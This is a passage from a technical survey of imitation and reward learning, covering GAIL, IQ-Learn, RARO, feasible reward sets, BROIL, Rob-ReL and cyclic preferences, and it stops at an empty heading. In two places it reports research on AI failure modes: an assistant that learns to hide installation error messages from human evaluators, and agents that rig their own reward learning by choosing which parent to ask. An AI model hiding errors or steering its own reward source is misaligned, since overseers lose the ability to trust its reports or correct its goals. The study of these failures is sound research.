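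In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) study inverse reinforcement learning as a two-step procedure that fits a reward to demonstrations and then trains a policy on it, with a bonus for randomness. They show that this procedure indirectly matches the expert's occupancy measure, and does so exactly if nothing restricts the reward. Mathematically, the reward acts as a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each state and action, which rise where the agent goes less often than the expert and fall where it goes more often. Ho and Ermon question why someone who only wants the policy should compute the reward.

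Exact matching is useless with a few recorded runs, because it would forbid every action that the expert didn't take in them. GAIL, the method named after the paper, matches approximately by training two networks in turn, the agent's policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the agent rather than the expert. The agent receives a reward of −ln D, which is higher when its behaviour looks more like the expert's. The reward is 0.22 when D = 0.8 and 1.61 when D = 0.2. With an ideal discriminator, this training minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal.

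GAIL outputs a policy. When that policy matches the demonstrations perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than D = 0.5 everywhere, so every action receives the same reward of 0.69 and the final reward contains no information about the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL does not recover the reward function.

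Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies as the experts. On the harder walking and running tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid it equalled the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Two methods that matched a fixed set of features did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. Cloning did better than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

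GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulator as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is a serious obstacle for a real robot, which can fall over.

### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the contest between two networks. They train a single Q-function, and the inverse soft-Bellman operator from the previous section turns it into a reward, r_Q. With the same kind of bonus for randomness as in Contrastive Preference Learning, the best policy for that reward gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). So one function determines both. Training maximises

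E_expert[r_Q(s, a)] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)] − penalty

The first term is the average implied reward of the expert's actions. The second is what the best policy could achieve from the initial states s₀ under the same reward, including the bonus. The objective therefore favours rewards under which the expert does nearly as well as the best policy, and the penalty keeps the implied rewards small. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q, so it has a single peak. This doesn't carry over to the parameters of a neural network, and tasks with continuous actions still need a separate policy network. Training was nevertheless stable in these experiments.

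With one demonstration per task, the average returns on five simulated robots were as follows.

| Robot | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

GAIL's humanoid result is hard to reconcile with Ho and Ermon's, in which it matched the expert throughout. Differences in the number of demonstrations and implementation details probably explain much of the discrepancy, so the size of IQ-Learn's lead is less certain than the fact that it leads.

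Unlike GAIL, IQ-Learn outputs a reward as well as a policy. On the hopping robot, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. Garg and colleagues warn that the learned reward depends on how the environment responds to actions, so it does not transfer easily to a new environment. A high correlation in the training environment also does not resolve the ambiguity in the café example, and IQ-Learn's penalty only selects one of the possible rewards.

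### Demonstrations for language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which only the reward is unknown. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding that token to the text gives the next state. The trial runs needed for an adversarial method like GAIL take only computing time, because the model produces them by generating text.

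Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, adapt GAIL to train models that reason before they answer. Expert demonstrations usually include only the answers, not the reasoning. To fine-tune on these answers, a developer would have to add up each answer's probability over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is not feasible. Their method, RARO, lets the model reason freely and judges only its answer. A critic sees the expert's answer and the model's, then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, the model gets 1 if the critic picks wrongly, and each gets a preset amount for a tie. An earlier version showed the critic one answer at a time. As the model improved, that critic could only guess, and its noisy rewards destabilised training.

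The same language model fills both roles, and the critic is also trained on stored answers from earlier in training so that it can still detect old faults. RARO beat the best alternative without a verifier by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle, combining four numbers to make 24, and by 8.2 points on harder mathematics. On the puzzle, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. For poetry, which has no such program, RARO's win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher than the best alternative's.

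*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It compares fine-tuning, an adversarial method and reinforcement learning with an answer checker on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The scores are averages over the three models, using the sparse-reward version of the adversarial method.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Adversarial method | Answer checker |
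|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.1 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 49.7 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Medical questions (MedReason) | 70.8 | 71.2 | 74.6 |

The adversarial method has a clear advantage only in school mathematics. With Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning did better on both of the other tests.

Matching may also be the wrong target when a question has many good answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording, and a student needs only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, therefore assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. They assume only that the true reward, which defines correctness, belongs to a known class.

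Maximum likelihood, the principle behind fine-tuning, can fail under this assumption. Suppose one candidate reward counts every answer as correct. A policy that memorises the training answers and writes nonsense for every other question is optimal under that candidate, and it gives the demonstrations the highest possible likelihood. An agent that must score at least as well as the demonstrator under every candidate avoids this failure, because it must also do well under the stricter candidates.

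Joshi and colleagues propose a learner close to Syed and Schapire's, reduced to a single step. If the demonstrator is always right, the number of demonstrations the learner needs grows with log|R|/ε, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards and ε is the acceptable shortfall. Syed and Schapire's analysis gives log|R|/ε². For a million candidates and a shortfall of 0.01, leaving out constant factors, the new bound gives about 1,400 demonstrations and the older one about 138,000. These figures don't depend on how many correct answers each question has. For a reward computed by a large network, log|R| can be as high as 32 times the number of parameters, so the bound is little help in estimating how much data a real model would need. The result is more useful as evidence about which assumption to make.

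### Mistakes and motives

People are forgetful, impatient and biased, so a method that infers their reward has to separate what they want from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

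Someone who pays for a gym and never goes may want to be fit but procrastinate. They may also be perfectly rational and want to pay and stay at home. Or they may want nothing and act from habit, or hate everything they do and always choose what they want least. All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the person for longer doesn't help us tell which is right.

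Choosing the simplest account probably won't pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct pair is enough to compute the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The last three accounts are close to that limit, because each can be built from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. The sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, which probably takes more code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is more complex but don't prove it, and all the comparisons assume a reasonable programming language. Simplicity also can't settle the direction of the reward, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner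 leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

They conclude that a designer has to add *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people want or how they reason that no observation can supply. An agent that acts on an inferred reward without such assumptions may do very badly. Whatever policy it follows, under some reward consistent with the observed behaviour its return falls short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst policy's could.

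Matching avoids the problem because an agent with the gym member's occupancy measure does as well as the gym member under all four accounts, so the designer never has to choose among them. But the agent also never goes to the gym, and if the first account is true, it has reproduced the gym member's procrastination. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that errors in expert data can propagate in this way.

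Syed and Schapire's signs are a normative assumption in this sense. The bad demonstrator's driving doesn't show whether the driver was incompetent or wanted to crash. The designer decided beforehand that collisions are bad.

### Whether imitation can exceed the demonstrator

Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that only something like reward maximisation can go well beyond what people already know how to do. The matching guarantees support him, since zero error in any of them means equalling the expert. RARO's adversarial reward can even discourage improvement. Its critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, so it could tell the model's answers apart if they were recognisably better. The model can still discover its own reasoning, because the demonstrations don't include any. Sun and van der Schaar describe a tighter limit for methods that learn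 from recorded behaviour without interaction, since these can't explore actions missing from the data.

Syed and Schapire's agent refutes the claim that an agent learning from demonstrations without knowing the true reward can never beat its teacher, but it is a weaker answer to Skalse. In every round the algorithm maximises a reward built from features whose signs the designer supplied, and it improved on the bad driver just as much with no driver to watch. The agent can outperform the demonstrator only as far as this partial knowledge of the reward and the available policies allow. In Skalse's example of a chess program, the designer might know that captured pieces and safe kings are good. If the demonstrator is a strong player who already trades these off efficiently, the guaranteed margin is zero. To find a brilliant sacrifice, the program would need to know how much each matters, or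 that the aim is to win.

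## Keeping a set of possible rewards instead of one

An agent that matches the demonstrator does as well as the demonstrator under every reward in a class that the designer fixes in advance. The designer can also use data to rule out some of these rewards, then choose behaviour that takes all the remaining ones into account.

### The feasible reward set

Let J_E(r) be the demonstrator's expected return under a reward function r, and let J*(r) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach under r. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the feasible reward set contains every r for which

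J*(r) − J_E(r) = 0

If the demonstrator may fall short by up to t, the set contains every r for which this difference is at most t.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) turns comparisons into constraints of the same kind. If people never make mistakes, a comparison rules out every reward that gives the chosen run a lower return than the other run. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a known choice probability fixes the difference in return between the two runs. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy the constraints from all the feedback.

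*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) uses the example of someone who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and always eats the muffin. Suppose each food has a reward between −1 and 1. The muffin has the highest reward, or ties for it, in a third of all combinations. If the person also says that they prefer cake to soup, half of those combinations remain. Watching the person eat more muffins does not reduce the set further.

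### What the data leave undetermined

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data of different kinds, and when this partial identifiability matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all the rewards that would have produced the same data give the same result in that use. For example, a designer who only needs an optimal policy doesn't need to know which of two rewards is correct if both have the same optimal policies.

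Two changes to a reward often go undetected. *Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Without discounting, a square with Φ = 5 adds 5 on entry and subtracts 5 on exit, so passing through it leaves the total reward unchanged. *Redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps the action's average reward the same. If an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 can become 11 and −9.

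| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator who sometimes takes each optimal action | Everything except which actions are optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often, at a known rate | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete runs | Shaping that gives all starting states the same Φ, and rewards that no run can reach | Yes |
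| Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Comparisons without mistakes | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more | Not always, if chance affects the outcome |

The first row holds only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action. This rules out a reward of zero for everything, because someone who valued the three foods equally would sometimes eat cake or soup. The feasible set defined above still contains the zero reward, and an agent that optimised it might do anything. The fourth row requires comparisons between segments of different lengths, including empty ones. If all the segments are equally long, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparisons, as in the corridor example.

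Comparisons with mistakes can contain more information about rewards than comparisons without them. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between 0 and 3 is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than a certain 1. If the best outcome were worth only 1.8, the gamble would be worth 0.9 and the certain 1 would be better. A person who never errs ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses the best outcome over the middle one 88% of the time when the best is worth 3 and 69% of the time when it is worth 1.8, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. This extra information comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

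Ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes, as with the café that moves to the other path. If the action always leads to the blue room in a new building, it earns 1 under one of the two rewards above and −9 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the effects of an action change, for any data that depend on the reward only through a Q-function, including demonstrations. The result requires rewards that can depend on the next state. Combining data sources helps if they leave different aspects of the reward ambiguous, but within one environment most sources leave similar aspects ambiguous, so data from several environments are more promising.

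The reward can also remain harmfully ambiguous when the people giving feedback can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant chose to hide errors. Suppose people who see this log think both explanations are equally likely, and the true rewards are 6 for installing openly and 4 for installing with errors hidden. The designer can learn only the average, 5, from their choices. Rewards of −10 for installing openly and 20 for installing with errors hidden have the same average, and a policy trained on them would hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can remain even when the designer knows exactly what people see and believe.

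### Averages and worst cases

When several rewards remain possible, the designer needs a rule for choosing between actions. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, B or C, and its owner cares about either speed or quiet. The speed reward has probability 0.7.

| Route | Speed reward | Quiet reward | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

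A has the highest average score, and C has the highest worst-case score. Choosing C instead of A lowers the average by 1 point but guarantees 6 whichever of the two rewards is true. Using only the most probable reward also leads to choosing A, and would do so even if the speed reward had probability 0.51, when A's average would be 5.1 and C's would still be 6.

That guarantee covers only the rewards in the set. Suppose the owner cares most about the neighbour's garden, which route C crosses, and the true rewards are 5 for A, 5 for B and −20 for C. The worst-case rule still chooses C, so the robot earns −20, and the calculation does not show that a reward is missing. Past deliveries may not show it either, because always taking route A is consistent with both the speed reward and the garden reward. If the true reward differs from some candidate by at most δ for every route, though, C still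 earns at least 6 − δ.

The average has the same weakness. Bayes' rule never raises the probability of a reward that starts at zero, however much data arrive.

### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two rules. Their method, BROIL, starts with a probability distribution over rewards, usually from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and looks for the policy π that maximises

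λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

Here R is the uncertain reward and ψ is a measure of performance, such as the policy's expected return. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average performance over the worst outcomes, which have total probability 1 − α. For example, α = 0.9 covers the worst tenth. The designer chooses λ between 0, where only the bad cases count, and 1, where only the overall average counts.

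For route A, the worst tenth falls entirely under the quiet reward, so its CVaR is 0 and its total is 7λ. Route C scores 6 for any λ. BROIL therefore chooses A if λ is above 6/7 (about 0.86) and C if it is below. Choosing a route at random does no better.

BROIL's choice can change if ψ measures the lead over a demonstrator. Suppose the owner has been taking route A and the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 already take this into account. Route C scores 4 less than the owner's route under the speed reward and 6 more under the quiet one. Its CVaR is −4 and its average is −1, while route A's CVaR and average are both 0. BROIL now chooses A for every λ. A cautious designer has to decide whether to guard against low returns or against doing worse than the demonstrator.

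If the environment is known and has finitely many states, a linear program finds the best policy efficiently. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Estimating the distribution over rewards is harder, because Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically has to solve the task again for each reward it considers. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and to environments with unknown dynamics.

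Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems. In one, a factory decides whether to replace parts as its machines age through four stages. Neglecting a machine costs little on average but can cost a lot, especially when the machine is old. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts at the second and third stages and always at the fourth. Intermediate values of λ lowered the average return slightly but greatly improved the worst outcomes.

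In the other problem, an agent saw one demonstration that crossed white cells and avoided red ones, then had to act in places where the shortest route crossed red. With λ = 0, BROIL avoided red completely when ψ measured how far its return exceeded the demonstrator's. When ψ was plain return, it took a short cut through one red cell, because white cells might be penalised too and the detour crossed more of them. BROIL did better on average and in the worst cases than two older methods that match feature totals. However, Brown and colleagues measured performance on the same distribution of rewards that BROIL had optimised, so the comparison does not test what happens when that distribution is wrong. They say that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

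### Whether worst-case choice is too cautious

Brown and colleagues object that a pure worst-case rule can produce absurd behaviour. A car might never merge onto a busy motorway, and a vacuum cleaner might avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava. This happens because the rule depends only on which rewards are in the set, not on how likely they are. In the delivery robot example, if the quiet reward had probability 0.001, route A would average 9.99, yet the worst-case rule would still choose C.

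CVaR handles this case better. At α = 0.9, the quiet reward would make up only one hundredth of the worst tenth, so route A's CVaR would be 9.9 and BROIL would choose A for every λ. So a designer with trustworthy probabilities has little reason to use the pure worst case.

However, data cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of two rewards that predict it equally well, because Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same factor. If the speed and quiet rewards fit all the owner's behaviour equally well, the odds of 7 to 3 are still the ones the designer started with, even after a thousand deliveries. For this reason, Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case, assuming only that the true reward is in the set, with no distribution over it. I find the objection to using the worst case convincing when the designer has independent evidence about what people usually want, but much weaker when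 the probabilities were only a convenient starting point.

### Grading rewards by compatibility

Feasible sets are hard to learn when there are many states. Suppose a task lasts one step, and in every state action 1 gives a reward of θ and action 2 gives 0, where θ is between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator takes action 1 everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the demonstrator takes action 2 in just one state and action 1 in the rest, only θ = 0 is feasible. A learner therefore has to see what the demonstrator does in every state to tell which set is right. Lazzati and colleagues use this example to prove that the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states, even though the reward has only one unknown number. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the proof to demonstrators who are only approximately optimal.

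Their solution replaces the yes-or-no test with a numerical measure. The *non-compatibility* of a reward is J*(r) − J_E(r), which is how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal performance under that reward. If the one-step task has a million equally likely states, one exceptional choice changes this difference by at most a millionth, so the learner can safely miss it.

The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without a reward. Given a candidate reward, it estimates the best possible return from the exploration data and the demonstrator's return from the demonstrations. The difference between these returns is the reward's non-compatibility, and CATY-IRL accepts the reward if its estimate of this difference is below a chosen threshold. With high probability, the estimate is within ε of the true value for all rewards at once. With a threshold of ε, CATY-IRL then accepts every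 feasible reward and rejects every reward whose non-compatibility is above 2ε.

The guarantee for large state spaces assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which d known features determine both the rewards and the effects of actions. For tasks of H steps and a failure probability of δ, the number of exploration runs grows with H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² and does not depend on the number of states. For a modest task with H = 10, d = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 180 million runs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Neither paper reports an experiment showing how many runs the method needs in practice.

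A reward can get a good grade and still be unsafe to optimise. This table adapts the food example of Lazzati and colleagues. The last column shows what an agent that maximised each reward would eat, and that food's true value to the person.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility | Agent's choice (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | Muffin (1) |
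| Slightly wrong | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | Cake (0.99) |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Soup (−1) |
| Wrong about soup | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | Soup (−1) |

The second and fourth rewards get the same grade, although one leads to an almost perfect choice and the other to the worst one. The demonstrations show only that the person eats muffins, so they can't distinguish between these two rewards. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't identify the true reward any better than the feasible set can.

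### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli define a loss for each use the designer might make of the reward. The loss measures the harm done by an output x if r is the true reward. Their rule chooses the x with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set of rewards. They call this minimum the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. If it is too large, the designer should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

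Rob-ReL applies this rule to estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, over the feasible set. Its estimate is the midpoint, (m + M)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. For the delivery robot, route A's return is 4 higher than route C's under the speed reward and 6 lower under the quiet one. The midpoint is −1 and the largest possible error is 5. A designer who picked one of the two rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by 10.

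With finite data, Rob-ReL's error is, with high probability, at most the uninformativeness plus ε. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. This guarantee assumes that the true reward satisfies every constraint, and that at least one reward satisfies them all with some slack. The second condition excludes demonstrators whom the designer declares exactly optimal, because slack in that constraint would require the demonstrator to do better than optimal.

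In the experiment, a simulated person, Alice, values balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL used one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of runs to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimated the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64. The feasible range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback did not determine which policy Alice prefers, and a method that reported only one fitted reward would have hidden this uncertainty.

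### Several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from multiple demonstrators who all make mistakes. The designer declares a bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Each bound defines a feasible set of rewards, and the method keeps the rewards that belong to every set. Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set of remaining rewards or leaves it unchanged.

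In the delivery example, someone who takes route C falls 4 short of the best route under both rewards, so a bound of 5 keeps both. If a second person, also with a bound of 5, takes route A, that choice rules out the quiet reward, because A falls 10 short under it. This works only if the bounds are right. If speed is what matters and the second person takes route B by mistake, the same bound rules out the true reward and keeps the quiet one.

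Assuming that no bound is too tight, Kim and colleagues prove that there are two situations in which the method can recover rewards that make the ideal policy optimal or nearly optimal. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally and has small bounds. In the second, every demonstrator may be poor, but each seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound.

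They tested both situations on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another square. The figures below show how far the ideal policy falls short under the learned reward, so lower is better. The baseline is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people are more likely to take better routes.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
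| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Baseline | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each one knows a single, different portal | Feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each one knows a single, different portal | Baseline | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator knows more than one portal, yet the feasible-set method finds a reward that nearly fits a policy using all 20. The method can therefore learn about behaviour better than any demonstrator's, though this depends on the declared bounds. The measure doesn't detect uninformative rewards, since a reward that is equal everywhere would score a perfect 0. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing the member of the set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, so in practice they also end up with one reward.

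In a language-model test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the demonstrators' responses and checked how often it ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one. A constant reward scores only 50% on this measure. The rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five, while the baseline averaged 32.3%. Kim and colleagues admit that designers often won't know the bounds, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

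### Agents that act while still learning

So far, the data have arrived before the agent acts, but an agent that learns its reward while pursuing it can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the parent's answer. The banker reward is easy to earn and is worth 10, while the doctor reward is worth 1. The child wants to maximise whichever reward it ends up with.

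Suppose the child knows that both parents would give the same answer but doesn't know which. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the reward, or its probability, and the agent's actions only provide evidence about it. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward R in each environment μ, such that after any complete history h,

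P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Now suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. This process is *riggable* because the agent's policy changes the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A process is *unriggable* if that average is the same for every policy, from any point onwards.

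Rigging can make an agent act against every reward it might adopt. If asking the mother lowers both the banker reward and the doctor reward by 1, asking the father is better under either. The child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its expected final reward in an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under all the rewards it could learn.

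Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still let the agent manipulate what it learns. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that reverses the reward, so that it earns a point if its side loses. Whether or not it presses the button, it has a 50% chance of a reward for white winning and a 50% chance of one for black winning. The average reward function is the same in both cases, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

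Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, if the designer allows a large enough set of environments. But the rewards in the new process can be strange. In one version, where the parents' answers are independent, a child whose parents both say "banker" gets 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. An agent would behave the same way in both processes, so the theorem doesn't make the original behaviour any better.

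A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue a counterfactual reward, the one it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own reward, but it would gain nothing by doing so if its goal were instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on.

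One test of the idea used a small grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further away. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Reward it truly earns | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
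| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, unknown to the agent | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what the mother will say but still has to visit her before the answer counts. In the second, it avoids asking because either answer would replace its even mixture of rewards with the lower doctor reward. In the third, the unriggable case, the agent asks the nearer parent even though that parent's answer may be wrong.

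The counterfactual agent does well partly because the test defines the mother's answer as correct, and the agent gets its reward from the same choice of default policy. A real designer would have to decide whose answer should count, and define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Making the process uninfluenceable therefore means settling these definitions in advance, when the designer knows least about what might go wrong.

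## Learning from preferences that no single reward explains

Suppose annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. They choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 70% of the time. A single reward function would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% win rate means a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the three preferences together would require A's reward to be about 2.54 higher than itself.

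If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair. Uneven data can be more misleading. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted reward matches the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that people choose A over C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that the response with the highest reward then depends on which pair is missing. That is A in this example, but it would be B if nobody compared A with B.

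A policy that always gives the same response loses 70% of the time to a policy that always gives the response that beats it. A policy that chooses A, B and C with probability one third each wins (50% + 30% + 70%)/3 = 50% of the time against a policy that always answers A, and the same is true against B and C. It is therefore a Nash policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time. No other mixture qualifies. For example, one that gives B more often than C loses more than half the time to a policy that always answers A.

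Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The 70% cycle, however, requires some annotators to have circular preferences. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three preferences, so the percentages from consistent people can add up to at most 200, and these add up to 210. Psychologists have long debated whether individuals have circular preferences, but Pásztor and colleagues cite observed cycles in human feedback and in labels generated by language models.

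### An unknown link function

Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If people choose A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each, the ranking is clear, but the model would use the first two figures to predict that people choose A over C 69% of the time. The only error may be the model's assumption that the link function is logistic.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaves the curve unknown:

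P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Φ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here Φ can be any nondecreasing function of the difference in reward. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. When KL measures the divergence, this policy has the same form as in DPO's derivation, so differences in reward are proportional to differences in the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). The constant of proportionality is unknown, but Φ can absorb it because Φ is also unknown. Training therefore looks for a policy whose log-ratio differences predict people's choices through some nondecreasing Φ.

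Kallus proposes three ways to do this. The first fits the best rising curve for each candidate policy and compares how well the policies then explain the choices. Its objective can be rough and hard to optimise, so the second estimates the curve by averaging the choices in comparisons with similar log-ratio differences. The third uses only the order of the differences, and trains the policy to make them larger where the first response won than where it lost. Because none of these methods can learn the scale of the reward, the designer then rescales the log-ratios until the policy's divergence equals the permitted amount.

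An unknown curve can also leave the relative sizes of the differences unclear. If every prompt had only two responses, differences of 1 and 2 on two prompts might fit the choices as well as differences of 1 and 10, although a difference of 10 would change the policy on the second prompt much more than a difference of 2. With three or more responses, the difference between the first and third must equal the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. With enough varied comparisons, this constraint determines all the differences except for their overall scale.

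The guarantees also require the policy class to contain the optimal policy and the data to cover the reference policy's responses. They assume that people share one reward and make random errors that don't depend on the responses. Groups that want different things generally break this assumption. No increasing link function can produce cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage of link functions.

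### Win rates in place of rewards

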